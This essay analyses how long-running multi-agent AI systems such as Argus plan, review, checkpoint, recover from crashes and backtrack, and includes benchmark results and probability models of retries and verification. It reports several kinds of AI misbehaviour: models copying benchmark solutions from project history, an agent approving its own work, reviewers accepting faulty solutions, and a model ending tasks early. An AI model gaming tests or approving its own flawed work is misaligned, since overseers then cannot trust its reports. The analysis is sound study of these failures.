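The Engineer's prompt lets it approve its own work on low-risk tasks that have passed a check, and the harness accepts the Engineer's judgement that a task qualifies. Work that closes a stage always goes to the Reviewer, and developers can make review compulsory for a whole field. In the software tests described below, the Engineer approved its own work on more than a third of the tasks, although the repository page for *Argus* presents a Reviewer's judgement as the normal end of a round.

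### Eight stages and the way back

For research projects the stages are research, plan, benchmark, run, analysis, draft, review and submission. Developers can define others for a different field. If $g_n$ is the stage after the Manager's $n$th decision, the next stage must satisfy

$$g_{n+1} \in \{g_n, \operatorname{next}(g_n)\} \cup \operatorname{prev}(g_n),$$

where $\operatorname{next}$ gives the stage immediately after and $\operatorname{prev}$ gives all the earlier ones. A project in analysis can stay there, move on to draft, or return to research, plan, benchmark or run. It can't jump ahead to submission. The same restriction applies after a return, so a project that goes from submission back to benchmark has to pass through run, analysis, draft and review again, although it keeps its accepted results.

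The rule limits the Manager's options but doesn't help it choose among them. EasyFoam has a procedure for finding the earliest stage implicated in a failure, whereas Argus relies on the Manager's judgement.

### How a mission runs

The whole project is a campaign, which the system divides into missions with one bounded task each. A mission consists of one or more rounds, in which the Engineer works and someone judges the result:

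1. The Manager commits to an objective, and the harness saves the campaign's identity so that it can survive a restart.
2. The Planner chooses a task in light of the backlog and the results so far. The harness assigns the task to one mission only, which prevents duplicate work.
3. The Engineer works for one round and returns its files and measurements. It also states whether it wants to skip independent review.
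4. If the rules allow a skip, the Engineer's own verdict counts. Otherwise a fresh Reviewer inspects the files and the record of what the Engineer ran, and does not rely on the Engineer's summary.
5. If the verdict is "continue", the Reviewer's suggested action becomes the Engineer's next task and another round begins.
6. If the verdict is "done" or "blocked", the mission ends and control returns to the Manager, which holds the project at its stage, advances it or sends it back.

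In the terms used earlier, a "continue" verdict is a retry with feedback, a new task from the Planner can be a replan, and the Manager's return to an earlier stage is a backtrack.

A mission can also end in a pause when a person has to decide something. To prevent endless work, the harness classifies each round by its progress, and stops or reformulates work that repeatedly changes no file and settles no decision. It tracks long outside jobs separately from the model's reasoning. It also checks the budget before work begins, and no agent can enlarge its own share. The team give no values for the progress and budget limits, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on them.

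### The checkpoint file

The Engineer and the Reviewer start each round in a new session, with no memory of the last one. They read the current state, references to the evidence, open questions and the next step from a shared text file called CHECKPOINT.md. The Engineer updates this file after working, then the Reviewer corrects it and makes the final edits for that round. If the Engineer approved its own work, the Engineer's version is kept.

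The file is much smaller than the event log, which keeps the full history. In one campaign, the file was 3,240 bytes and the log about 384 million. The file's small size keeps each agent's context short, but a mistake in it can mislead every agent that reads it later. In the schools example, a false statement in the file that all the meter readings were in kilowatt-hours would make the error harder to find, unless the Reviewer checked it against the original files.

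Records of failure are useful too. In a campaign on the Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture, a problem about cycles in graphs, the Planner began with the easiest test that could rule out a proposed approach. The approach failed before the Engineer had spent time on a long proof. The failure stayed on record, and later missions built on one another to produce six results. The Reviewer accepted all six, but no outside mathematician reviewed them.

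### Six research papers

The largest demonstration of the stage rule is a set of six paper-writing campaigns. People supplied the initial objectives and the computers, and the agents handled the experiments, writing and internal review. The topics included agents that operate software through its graphical interface and ways to shrink models so they cost less to run.

The campaigns took 640 hours in total, although some overlapped. They comprised 254 missions and 576 Engineer rounds. The Reviewer asked for revisions 286 times, about once every two rounds, while the Manager sent a project back to an earlier stage only 16 times. Even the shortest campaign, at 20.8 hours, needed 28 Engineer rounds and 19 revisions.

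All six campaigns ended with a manuscript of 10 to 13 pages in the format of a major AI conference. Several report negative results because the original hypothesis failed. Argus used its own checks to decide when a paper was complete, and automated reviewers also wrote the 436 reviews stored during the campaigns. The campaigns therefore show that Argus can keep a project going through many rejections, but they are poor evidence that the papers are good.

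The system's records could also conflict about whether a project had finished. In one campaign, the Manager's record showed a complete submission, while a separate quality record was still marked "blocked" because of an unresolved check on the Manager's authority. The team concluded that the system should reconcile the two records before anyone treats the quality record as a certificate.

### From a failed method to a negative result

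One of the six campaigns accounts for nine of the 16 returns. It lasted 163.6 hours, and its aim was to find a method that reduced multimodal hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image.

Seven of the returns came within a 12-hour period early on. In some, the agents had failed to reproduce an existing method they needed for comparison. In others, a proposed method produced the same output as the unmodified model, or didn't show an effect they had specified in advance. Each time, the Manager sent the project back before the agents had run a large experiment on a weak idea.

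The Planner then proposed a different paper that would examine how existing methods fail instead of presenting a new one. The Manager approved the change, and the Engineer tested five methods on three benchmarks, which produced 4,500 scored results. Some methods had no effect and others made the model worse. The Reviewer checked that each of these claims matched the recorded outputs.

Near the end, the Manager sent the project back twice more, both times to the benchmark stage, because the submission checks had found gaps in the record of how the scores were produced and in the data on GPU use. The agents fixed the gaps, kept the rest of the research and finished a 10-page paper.

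This campaign is the clearest example of what returning to an earlier stage can do. The early returns stopped bad ideas before much work had gone into them, and the late ones fixed specific faults without a restart. The change of topic is harder to judge, because a study of why methods fail can be valuable but is also what a system might produce after failing to find a method that works. The change is more credible because the effects were specified in advance and there were 4,500 results. The team did not run a matching project without returns for this campaign or the other five.

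A smaller case has the advantage of an outside grader. In a data science competition on predicting the properties of materials that conduct electricity and let light through, Argus's first approach had an error of 0.208. The agents switched to a strong method that was already public and cut the error to 0.06402, just inside the bronze-medal threshold of 0.06582. Changing course clearly helped, though it is unclear from the published account whether the Manager reopened an earlier stage to do it.

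### Results on software repair

The main controlled comparison uses SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks from real software projects. An agent changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. *Argus* compares GPT-5.5 running inside Argus with GPT-5.5 running as a single agent in GitHub Copilot, a coding tool. Argus solved about 78% of the tasks and the single agent about 59%, but Argus used 1.41 times as many tokens. The baseline looks fair because it is close to the 58.6% that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports for the model on the same test.

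The tasks took these paths through Argus's checks:

| First verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The Engineer approved its own work | 265 |
| The Reviewer accepted the work | 388 |
| The Reviewer asked for a revision | 43 |
| The Reviewer declared the task blocked | 35 |

After revision, 34 of the 43 solutions passed the official tests, and in 22 of those cases the Reviewer had also approved the new version. Argus's lead is 19 percentage points, or about 139 tasks. Even if all 34 solutions would have failed without revision, the revisions added less than five of those points.

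A score of 78% leaves about 160 failures. The blocked tasks and the unsuccessful revisions account for at most 44 of them, so the Reviewer or the Engineer accepted more than 100 solutions at the first attempt that then failed the official tests. The 35 blocked verdicts are still useful because they warn the user that the work is unfinished, but the published counts don't show how many of those tasks Argus had actually solved.

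Some of the apparent misses may come from errors in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of the same 731 tasks by AI agents and experienced engineers, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two. If OpenAI's estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least eight points of Argus's 78% must come from broken tasks.

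Both systems faced the same flawed tasks, so the flaws alone do not explain the 19-point gap. Copying solutions could have helped one system more than the other. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history. If that history was available in these runs, the system that spent more time exploring had more chances to find it.

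The experiment shows that Argus as a whole did better than a single agent, but not why, because Argus adds planning, separate roles, review and a memory that carries over between tasks all at once. By the last completed batch, the memory held 478 reusable procedures and 352 pages of notes. Input tokens per task fell from 2.95 million in the first six batches to 2.33 million in batches 19 to 22, perhaps because the notes were helping. They then rose to 3.72 million in the last two batches, which contained many difficult tasks. The team did not repeat any tasks with the memory frozen, so they can't separate the effect of the notes from changes in the tasks.

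The evaluation also lacked a single-agent baseline with the same extra tokens. That kind of baseline came close to matching Meng and Zhang's orchestrator.

The effect of review is also uncertain, because Argus decided which tasks needed a Reviewer and tended to choose demanding ones. Reviewed tasks used 2.75 times as many input tokens as the others and took 1.8 times as long. A lower success rate among them would therefore be weak evidence of the Reviewer's effect. Assigning review at random would make reviewed and unreviewed tasks comparable. It would also help to establish how often the Reviewer approves faulty work, and therefore how far its approval should be trusted.

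Backtracking plays little part in these results. The eight research stages do not apply to software repair, and the published counts cover revisions within a mission, which are retries. The team propose further experiments to separate the effects of memory, roles and review. Measuring the effect of backtracking would require another experiment, in which two versions of Argus work on the same projects and differ only in whether the Manager can reopen a stage.

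### When an early plan binds later agents

The ability to go back does not help if the agents keep following a bad plan. *Argus* calls one form of this problem "endogenous harnessing", in which the system obeys a constraint it created for itself. The Planner chooses an approach using what it knows at the time and writes it into the mission. The Engineer then treats that approach as the task and the Reviewer judges the work against it, so the agents can keep following an early guess even after they have learned more.

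The team's example comes from an internal project on verifying a computer system. The Planner required a type of solution that the report calls a "skip-zero candidate", and the Engineer produced one. The Reviewer found another way of checking the system that would have met the same need more directly. It could reject the work, ask for a revision or escalate, but it could not change the mission, so it recorded the idea and the task stayed the same. The project's data are not public, so others cannot examine the case or tell how common such cases are.

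Something similar could happen with the schools. Suppose the Planner sees ten schools with very high electricity use, assumes the figures are real, and asks for a model that treats heavy users as a separate group. The Engineer builds it, and it fits the data well. The Reviewer notices that the ten schools use about a thousand times as much electricity as the others, which suggests a unit error. It could escalate this, and the Manager could then reopen the cleaning stage. But the model meets the mission's requirements, so the Reviewer may well approve it and mention the possible error only in a note.

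The team proposes separating two kinds of instruction that Argus currently stores together. Limits on authority, bans on extending trust to something new and protections against irreversible actions should remain hard to change. Choices of method, validator or data representation should be treated as hypotheses that any agent can revise if it has evidence against them. In the schools example, the Reviewer could then replace the instruction to model heavy users separately with an instruction to check the units.

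The team argue that a stronger model would not solve this problem, because the system had already found the better answer but lacked the authority to act on it. That fits their example, although a stronger Planner might have chosen the better approach in the first place. They have not tested the remedy. The remedy also weakens the separation of roles meant to stop the project from drifting, since a Reviewer that misread a correct result could overturn a sound plan.

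## What is saved so that work can be resumed, inspected or undone

Reopening the cleaning stage is useful only if the raw meter files still exist and the system can trace which later results came from the bad table. After a crash, a new process needs a record of what the old one had finished. For both purposes, long-running systems keep an event log, a snapshot of the current state, and a workspace of artifacts.

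### The log, the snapshot and the workspace

The event log is an append-only record of model outputs, tool calls, results and decisions. In the schools example, it would show the cleaning worker opening the first watt-hour file and reading it as kilowatt-hours. The snapshot is much shorter and gives only the current position: collecting and cleaning are complete, modelling is open, and the report comes next. The workspace holds the meter files, the cleaned table and the code.

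Each store is a poor substitute for the others. A snapshot shows that cleaning is complete but not how the worker did it. The log records how, but a new process would have to read thousands of events to work out where the project stands. Neither helps much if the table itself is lost.

Where the saved data is kept also matters. Anthropic at first ran its hosted agent service with the log, the harness and the agent's files in one container, an isolated environment for running programs. If the container failed, the log was lost. Engineers also struggled to diagnose problems, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, engineers had to open the container, which often held a customer's data.

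Anthropic then moved the log and the harness out of the container. If a container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new container built from a standard recipe. If the harness fails, a replacement fetches the log and continues from the last event. The recipe can download a code repository, but it can't recreate a half-finished table that existed only in the old container, so the workspace has to be saved separately from the log.

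### Why a transcript is not enough

One way to resume a task is to give a model the old conversation and ask it to continue. But a long conversation has to be shortened to fit the context, and Anthropic points out that it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. Anthropic's service keeps the full log outside the context, so the harness can fetch part of it, such as the events just before a mistake.

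A conversation also contains statements about files, not the files themselves. If a worker wrote that it had saved a table with forty schools, this may have been wrong at the time, or another worker may have changed the table since. StateGate deals with this by keeping a progress record that the worker cannot write to.

The end of the transcript is the least reliable part. Its last entry may be a command to start a two-hour calculation, with no record of whether the calculation ran. A model reading the transcript has to infer this without evidence, and two models may reach different conclusions.

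### A crash during the modelling stage

Suppose the modelling stage has three parts. A language model chooses which factors to include, the harness buys weather records from a paid service, and a program fits the statistical model. The first two parts together take half an hour, and the third takes 90 minutes. The server crashes an hour into the third part, 90 minutes after the stage began.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents a task as a graph in which each node is a piece of work. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the framework saves a snapshot after each super-step, a round that runs all the nodes scheduled for it. If each of the four stages is one node, four checkpoints exist at the time of the crash: an empty one, one with the original request, one from after collecting and one from after cleaning. The last checkpoint lists modelling as the next node.

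The operator restarts the run under the same identifier, and LangGraph loads that checkpoint. LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that the run resumes from the beginning of the interrupted node, not from the line of code where it stopped. So the language model chooses the factors again, perhaps differently, and the harness buys the weather records a second time.

Developers can prevent this by wrapping each operation in a task, whose result LangGraph saves separately. After a restart the node still runs from the top, but it reads the chosen factors and the weather records from storage and repeats only the unfinished calculation. When several nodes run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph also keeps the results of the nodes that succeeded.

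How much work survives a crash also depends on a LangGraph setting. In "sync" mode, LangGraph writes each checkpoint before it starts the next step. In "async" mode, it writes the checkpoint while the next step runs, which is faster but carries a small risk of losing the checkpoint. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash would lose all 5.5 hours of work since the start.

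Temporal, a system for running long business processes, uses an event log instead of snapshots. Developers write a workflow, which is ordinary code that decides what happens and in what order. The workflow hands uncertain or external work, such as calling a language model or downloading a file, to separate functions called activities. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows how recovery works:

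1. Temporal records the original input and, as each activity finishes, its result.
2. The process running the workflow dies. If it was in the middle of workflow code, Temporal waits for a timeout, 10 seconds by default, and then schedules the work again.
3. A new process fetches the event history and runs the workflow code from the beginning.
4. When the code asks for an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result and does not run the activity.
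5. When the code gets past the last recorded event, activities run for real again.

In the schools example, the new process gets through the collecting and cleaning steps almost immediately. It reads the language model's choice of factors from the history, so the choice can't change. The calculation has no recorded result, so it has to start again.

| After the crash | LangGraph, one node per stage | LangGraph, one task per operation | Temporal, one activity per operation |
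|---|---|---|---|
| Collected files and cleaned table | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Choice of factors | The model chooses again | Read from storage | Read from the event history |
| Weather records | Bought again | Read from storage | Read from the event history |
| Unfinished calculation | Starts again | Starts again | Starts again |
| Work lost | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The size of the recorded unit therefore matters more than the choice of product. Developers can also combine the two products by using Temporal's *LangGraph integration* to run each LangGraph node as a Temporal activity. Within a long calculation, how often to save depends on the overhead of each save and the chance of failure.

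Temporal's method works only if the workflow code, given the same input, makes the same requests in the same order every time. The walkthrough shows a violation in a daily report that waits four hours if a random number is at least 50. In the first run the number is 84, so the history records a wait. During recovery the number is 14, so the code skips the wait and requests the next activity, and the mismatch stops the replay. A supervising model that chose the next stage directly inside the workflow code could cause the same failure. The call to the model belongs in an activity, where Temporal records the decision.

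Neither scheme would detect the unit error, so both would restore the bad table. To backtrack in LangGraph, the operator or the supervisor's program can start a new branch from the checkpoint saved before cleaning. In Temporal, the developer can write a workflow that calls the cleaning activity again, which adds a second result after the first. The documentation shows that these moves are possible but has no data on whether agents do better work when they can make them.

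### Saving progress in files

Agents that write code or reports already work with files, so some designers use files as the saved state. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such agents to software engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. In its design, an initialiser agent first turns the user's request into a set of files. AI Engineer (2026), covering the design at its European conference, lists a feature list, a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository. Git, a version control system, keeps earlier versions of files so that an agent can return to them.

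Each entry in the feature list has a flag that records whether the feature passes its tests. The team stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it. A coding agent builds one feature at a time and leaves updated files for the next session. The notes and flags act as the snapshot, and Git protects the workspace. Git also provides a partial log, which records saved changes but not failed commands or most of the reasoning.

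Anthropic originally chose this design partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early. Anthropic had found that compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary of its earlier work, did not stop the model from doing so. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so Anthropic stopped clearing the context between sessions and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction. Notes and version history are still useful with any model when a machine fails or a person wants to check the work.

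Claude Code Projects, which Anthropic released in beta on 17 September 2026, applies similar ideas to several agents at once. The user has one conversation with Claude, which divides the work into parallel threads that run in the cloud and continue after the user closes the laptop. According to Anthropic, each thread starts with the project's files, code repositories, instructions and memory, and a shared Library collects the files Claude produces. The beta had reached the company's Team and Enterprise plans by 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Articles* page.

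Each thread works on its own copy of the code and its own branch, a separate line of changes in Git. 鲍 reports in *Claude Code推出Projects*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the user sees an ordinary merge conflict if two threads alter the same passage. Separate branches make bad code fairly easy to undo, because the user can reject one and keep the others. But all the threads share one memory, which might hold a new release date or the reason for dropping a feature. A wrong entry there could mislead every thread, including ones whose code is sound.

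PaperClaw, a research system that Ye, Liu and colleagues built at the University of Tokyo, relies on files even more heavily. Their 2026 paper, *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, describes one main record for each level of a project. One file covers the field of study, another sets out the idea, and a third maps the hypotheses and their results. The system updates a file by replacing it in a single operation, so a crash should not leave half an update behind. A person reading the files sees the same state that the program acts on.

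After an interruption, PaperClaw searches the map for hypotheses still marked "untested". Each one goes through planning, an experiment and a report, which ends in a verdict of supported, partially supported, refuted or inconclusive. It skips hypotheses that already have a verdict, so it doesn't repeat finished experiments.

The same rule could make backtracking harder. If PaperClaw tested whether older schools use more electricity, but used the table with the unit error, the map would show a verdict and the loop would move on. Something else would have to mark the verdict as invalid, as EasyFoam does with affected artifacts, before the experiment could run again.

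AgentR, a system for reviewing scientific literature, keeps its main records in a database instead of files (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026). These permanent records include the research question, the search queries and the assessment of each paper. AgentR marks each stage as not started, in progress, completed or failed. A separate queue in Redis, a fast data store that normally works in memory, hands jobs to workers. If a call to a language model fails, the queue retries it after progressively longer delays.

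AgentR keeps its queue separate from its database, so one can be lost while the other survives. The database may then show a paper as in progress although no worker has the job. AgentR looks for these orphaned jobs, but its procedure for rebuilding a lost queue from the database is only partly finished. The prototype completed 99.2% of its language-model jobs, which shows that it worked steadily in the recorded use. That figure doesn't measure recovery from a serious crash or the accuracy of the assessments.

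### Effects outside the system

Restoring a context or a folder does not unsend an email or reverse a payment. *Work Agents* makes a related distinction between artifacts, such as spreadsheets, and changes in other applications, such as updated records and sent messages. An agent can replace a spreadsheet with an earlier version, but people may already have acted on a message it sent.

The hardest case is a crash just after an external effect and just before the system records it. *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints* uses a refund as its example. After the crash, the agent has no local receipt, whether the refund never went out or succeeded moments earlier. More frequent checkpoints shorten the gap between the refund and its record but can't close it, because the payment service and the agent's storage are separate systems.

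Many frameworks therefore repeat the interrupted step. LlamaIndex, another agent framework, reruns a step from the start if it was cut off midway, so the step's effects must be safe to repeat. Engineers call an operation idempotent when doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a school's floor area to 4,000 square metres is idempotent, while adding 4,000 to it isn't. A textbook chapter published by Manning calls idempotence essential because systems often can't guarantee that every step happens exactly once.

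Repeating a payment or purchase request normally repeats the transaction, but a service can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to its request. The service stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives later, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else.

This protection can fail when a language model writes the request. Suppose the cleaning worker emails the meter supplier to ask which units the ten files use, and the system crashes before it records the message. On restart, the harness calls the model again, the model words the question differently, and the harness creates a new key. A service that checks for duplicates by comparing either keys or text treats the message as a new request, so the supplier gets two emails. A second email is only a nuisance, but the same failure could also duplicate an order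 for replacement meters, which would be expensive.

It is safer for the model to write the request once and for the harness to save the full text and the key before sending it. After a crash, the harness sends the saved version without calling the model again. The key should come from the run and the step, because the wording of the request can change. It also needs an attempt number, because if the supervisor later reopens the cleaning stage to order different data, a key based only on the stage name would make the service return the old order. The harness therefore has to distinguish between repeating a step because its outcome is unknown and deliberately doing it again.

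Some services, such as ordinary email, don't accept these keys. The harness can then check whether the step already took effect before repeating it, for instance by searching the sent folder. If the check is inconclusive, asking a person may be better than guessing.

### Compensating actions

An effect that the system can't erase may still have a remedy. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a general method in 1987 for database operations too long to run as a single transaction. Their "saga" divides the operation into steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, and gives each step that may need undoing a compensating action $C_i$. The system then carries out either the whole sequence

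$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or, if it has to give up after step $j$,

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

The remedies run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent books an engineer to inspect the ten meters, buys weather records for the dates of the visit, and then learns that the supplier has confirmed the units. It returns the weather records and then cancels the engineer's visit.

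A compensating action does not fully undo the original one. The engineer may charge a cancellation fee, and the weather service may refuse a refund. If the agent has already published the absurd average, it can publish a correction, but a newspaper may have printed the figure by then. Compensation can also fail partway through, so compensating actions must themselves be recorded and safe to repeat. Because of the gap described above, it may also be unclear after a crash whether there is anything to compensate.

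Undoing an agent's work is harder than undoing the work of Garcia-Molina and Salem's programs, because a programmer who fixes the steps in advance can write a remedy for each one, while an agent chooses its steps as it works. One practical answer is to let agents freely use only external tools that have an undo operation, and to require a check before they use any others. The check can be human approval if the system can wait for it. *Durability and failure*, a guide from the software vendor Akka, requires a paused run to survive crashes, software updates and days without an answer.

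### Tracing, branching and correcting

The records used for recovery also let people find out what went wrong. When the draft report gives an average of 50 million kilowatt-hours, an engineer can trace the figure back through the model and the cleaned table to the step that read the ten files. LangGraph stores each checkpoint with its time, a link to the previous checkpoint, the outputs that changed the state and the node due to run next, so an engineer can search the history for the last state before cleaning began.

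"Replay" means different things in Temporal and LangGraph. Temporal reproduces the recorded path so that the run can continue. LangChain warns that LangGraph runs everything after the chosen checkpoint again, including calls to language models and outside services. If an engineer replays a LangGraph run to learn why the model made a bad choice, the model may make a different, better choice, and the replay may also trigger a second purchase. Any explanation of the original choice is in the recorded output.

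Running the steps again is more useful for trying alternatives. An engineer could branch from the checkpoint saved after the collecting stage, tell one cleaning worker to check units, and leave the first run as it was. Claude Code has a similar command, /fork, which Anthropic describes as copying a whole session into a new one that runs alongside it. The branches may still share files and outside contacts. If both write to the same folder, one can overwrite the other's table, and both send their emails to the same supplier.

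A person can also correct the saved state directly. LangGraph writes the correction as a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged, so the history still shows the state the agents were using before. But the correction follows the same rules as any other update, and some fields add new values to old ones instead of replacing them. If the list of accepted meter files is such a field, an engineer who tries to remove ten bad files from a list of forty by submitting the thirty good ones ends up with seventy entries.

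### When saved records go out of date

A saved record can be out of date by the time an agent reads it, and the agent may take it as current. For example, a feature marked as passing its tests may have stopped working after a change elsewhere in the code. An outdated line in Argus's CHECKPOINT.md could mislead an agent in the same way.

Durable execution makes this problem less visible. LangChain lists the ability to resume after a week as an advantage of durable execution, but the resumed run uses the results it stored before the pause. If the supplier replaced the ten faulty files on Tuesday and the run resumes on Friday, the collecting stage is already marked complete, so the agents continue with the old files, which match the run's own records but no longer match the supplier's.

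Systems can reduce the danger by storing, with each result, the versions of the inputs it came from. Before reusing the cleaned table, the harness would compare the stored versions with the supplier's current files, find that ten had changed, and reopen the cleaning stage. This is easy for files, since a program can compute a short fingerprint of each one and compare the fingerprints. A sentence in a progress note, such as "the supplier confirmed the units", is harder to check because there is no file to compare it with. Adding the date and a link to the supplier's message would at least let the next agent check it.

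## What probability says about retrying and backtracking

A supervisor can use saved records to reopen an earlier stage, but doing so takes hours that it could spend on another retry. We can use simple probability to estimate when each move is worth the time. The calculations describe idealised supervisors, so they don't test backtracking or any real system. Numbers without a named source are illustrations.

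### How errors add up

Suppose a task has eight stages, each stage succeeds with probability 0.9 if the earlier ones did, and nothing catches or repairs a mistake. The chance that all eight succeed is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Making each step more reliable only delays the decline in the chance of a flawless run. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this figure only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and their errors are not independent.

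Dependence between stages can make the true figure higher or lower. If half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate of 1 per stage, and the other half have a rate of 0.8, the average is still 0.9 but the chance of completing eight stages rises to 0.58. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports results both above and below the predicted figure. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The average across all ten models tested fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the same calculation predicts about 34%.

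A version of this model uses time instead of stages. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, it has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, and so a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Later analyses found that success rates fall more slowly than this on long tasks, and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

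*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same flattening even if the failure rate is constant within every task, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one dataset, repeated runs of five frontier models suggested either that the failure rate rises during a task or that the time a human needs is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. In a second dataset, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. It is therefore still unclear whether a supervisor should expect a higher failure rate in late stages than in early ones.

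### What a verifier adds

Now put a verifier after each stage. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $a$ the chance that the verifier accepts correct work, and $b$ the chance that it accepts wrong work. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $ap$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $b(1-p)$. If attempts are independent and the harness retries until the verifier accepts one, the rejected attempts drop out of the calculation:

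$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

The average number of attempts is $1/(ap + b(1-p))$. With $p = 0.9$ and $a = 0.95$, the result depends heavily on $b$:

| Verifier | Each stage correct | All eight correct | Attempts per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| $b = 0.95$ | 0.900 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| $b = 0.30$ | 0.966 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| $b = 0.05$ | 0.994 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

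Acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by $a/b$, where $a$ is the probability that the verifier accepts correct work and $b$ is the probability that it accepts wrong work. If the two are equal, verification uses compute without changing the odds. With $b = 0.30$, acceptance raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 28 to 1. On a hard stage, where only 30% of attempts are correct, work accepted by the same verifier is correct just 58% of the time.

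More retries do not raise this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending with correct work after at most $N$ attempts. In the notation used here it is

$$\frac{ap}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = ap + b(1-p).$$

In the example with $b = 0.30$, three attempts reach 0.965, just below the limit of 0.966. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same kind of limit for programs checked by tests, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers carried a penalty. For long workflows, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) bounds each step's chance of failure by $\rho^R + \alpha$, where $R$ is the number of tries allowed. Extra tries shrink the first term but not $\alpha$, which comes from verification errors.

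A value of 0.30 for $b$ is realistic for some tests. Iyengar compared 17 older models on a set of short programming problems and found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch, so developers need to measure a verifier again when they change the worker.

A gate can also reduce the success rate if no retry follows a rejection. In Iyengar's analysis of a software-repair agent, using a model to accept or reject the agent's single attempt lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

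### When failed retries point to an earlier stage

Suppose a gate after the modelling stage rejects any model of the schools' electricity use whose predictions are implausible. The supervisor assigns a 20% probability to the cleaned table being faulty. Each modelling attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 if the table is sound and never succeeds if it is faulty. Attempts are independent, and the gate makes no mistakes.

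By Bayes' rule, the chance of a faulty table after $n$ failed attempts is

$$\pi_n = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4^n}.$$

This gives 0.38 after one failure, 0.61 after two and 0.80 after three. Each failure makes bad luck a less likely explanation, even though the supervisor has learned nothing new about the table itself.

The inference is weaker if later stages can sometimes succeed despite a faulty input. If modelling on a faulty table passes the gate 20% of the time, the three probabilities fall to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* tested pipelines where each stage sees only the previous stage's output, and found that a single fault in the first stage left between 23% and 67% of normal performance, depending on the model.

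If the gate passes faulty and sound inputs equally often, failures give no evidence about whether the table is faulty. This happened in the original schools example, where the watt-hour error passed both gates, so the supervisor had no failed retries to learn from.

### Comparing the two moves by cost

Knowing that the table is probably faulty does not settle what to do, because backtracking takes longer. Retrying the modelling takes two hours. Cleaning the data again and then modelling takes three. Let $\pi$ be the current probability that the table is faulty, and suppose that a fresh cleaning gives a sound table with probability 0.8. The chances of success per hour are

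$$\text{retry: } \frac{(1-\pi)\times 0.6}{2}, \qquad \text{backtrack: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{3} = 0.16.$$

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the table is faulty | Retry, success per hour | Backtrack, success per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The supervisor should retry once after the first failure and backtrack after the second. The 0.6 cancels out of the comparison, so the general rule is to backtrack when

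$$\pi > 1 - r\,\frac{c_{\text{retry}}}{c_{\text{back}}},$$

where $r$ is the chance that the reopened stage gives a sound result and each $c$ is the cost of a move. Here the threshold is 0.47. If the suspect stage were collecting, the move would take six hours and the threshold would rise to 0.73, so the supervisor should wait for a third failure.

This rule is based only on the next move, but in this case it gives the same answer as calculating the total remaining time. After the first failure, a supervisor that retries once before each backtrack needs 5.8 more hours on average. Backtracking immediately every time takes 6.25 hours, and retrying twice before each backtrack takes 6.3. The differences are small, so a rough estimate of the probabilities is often good enough.

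### When attempts repeat the same mistake

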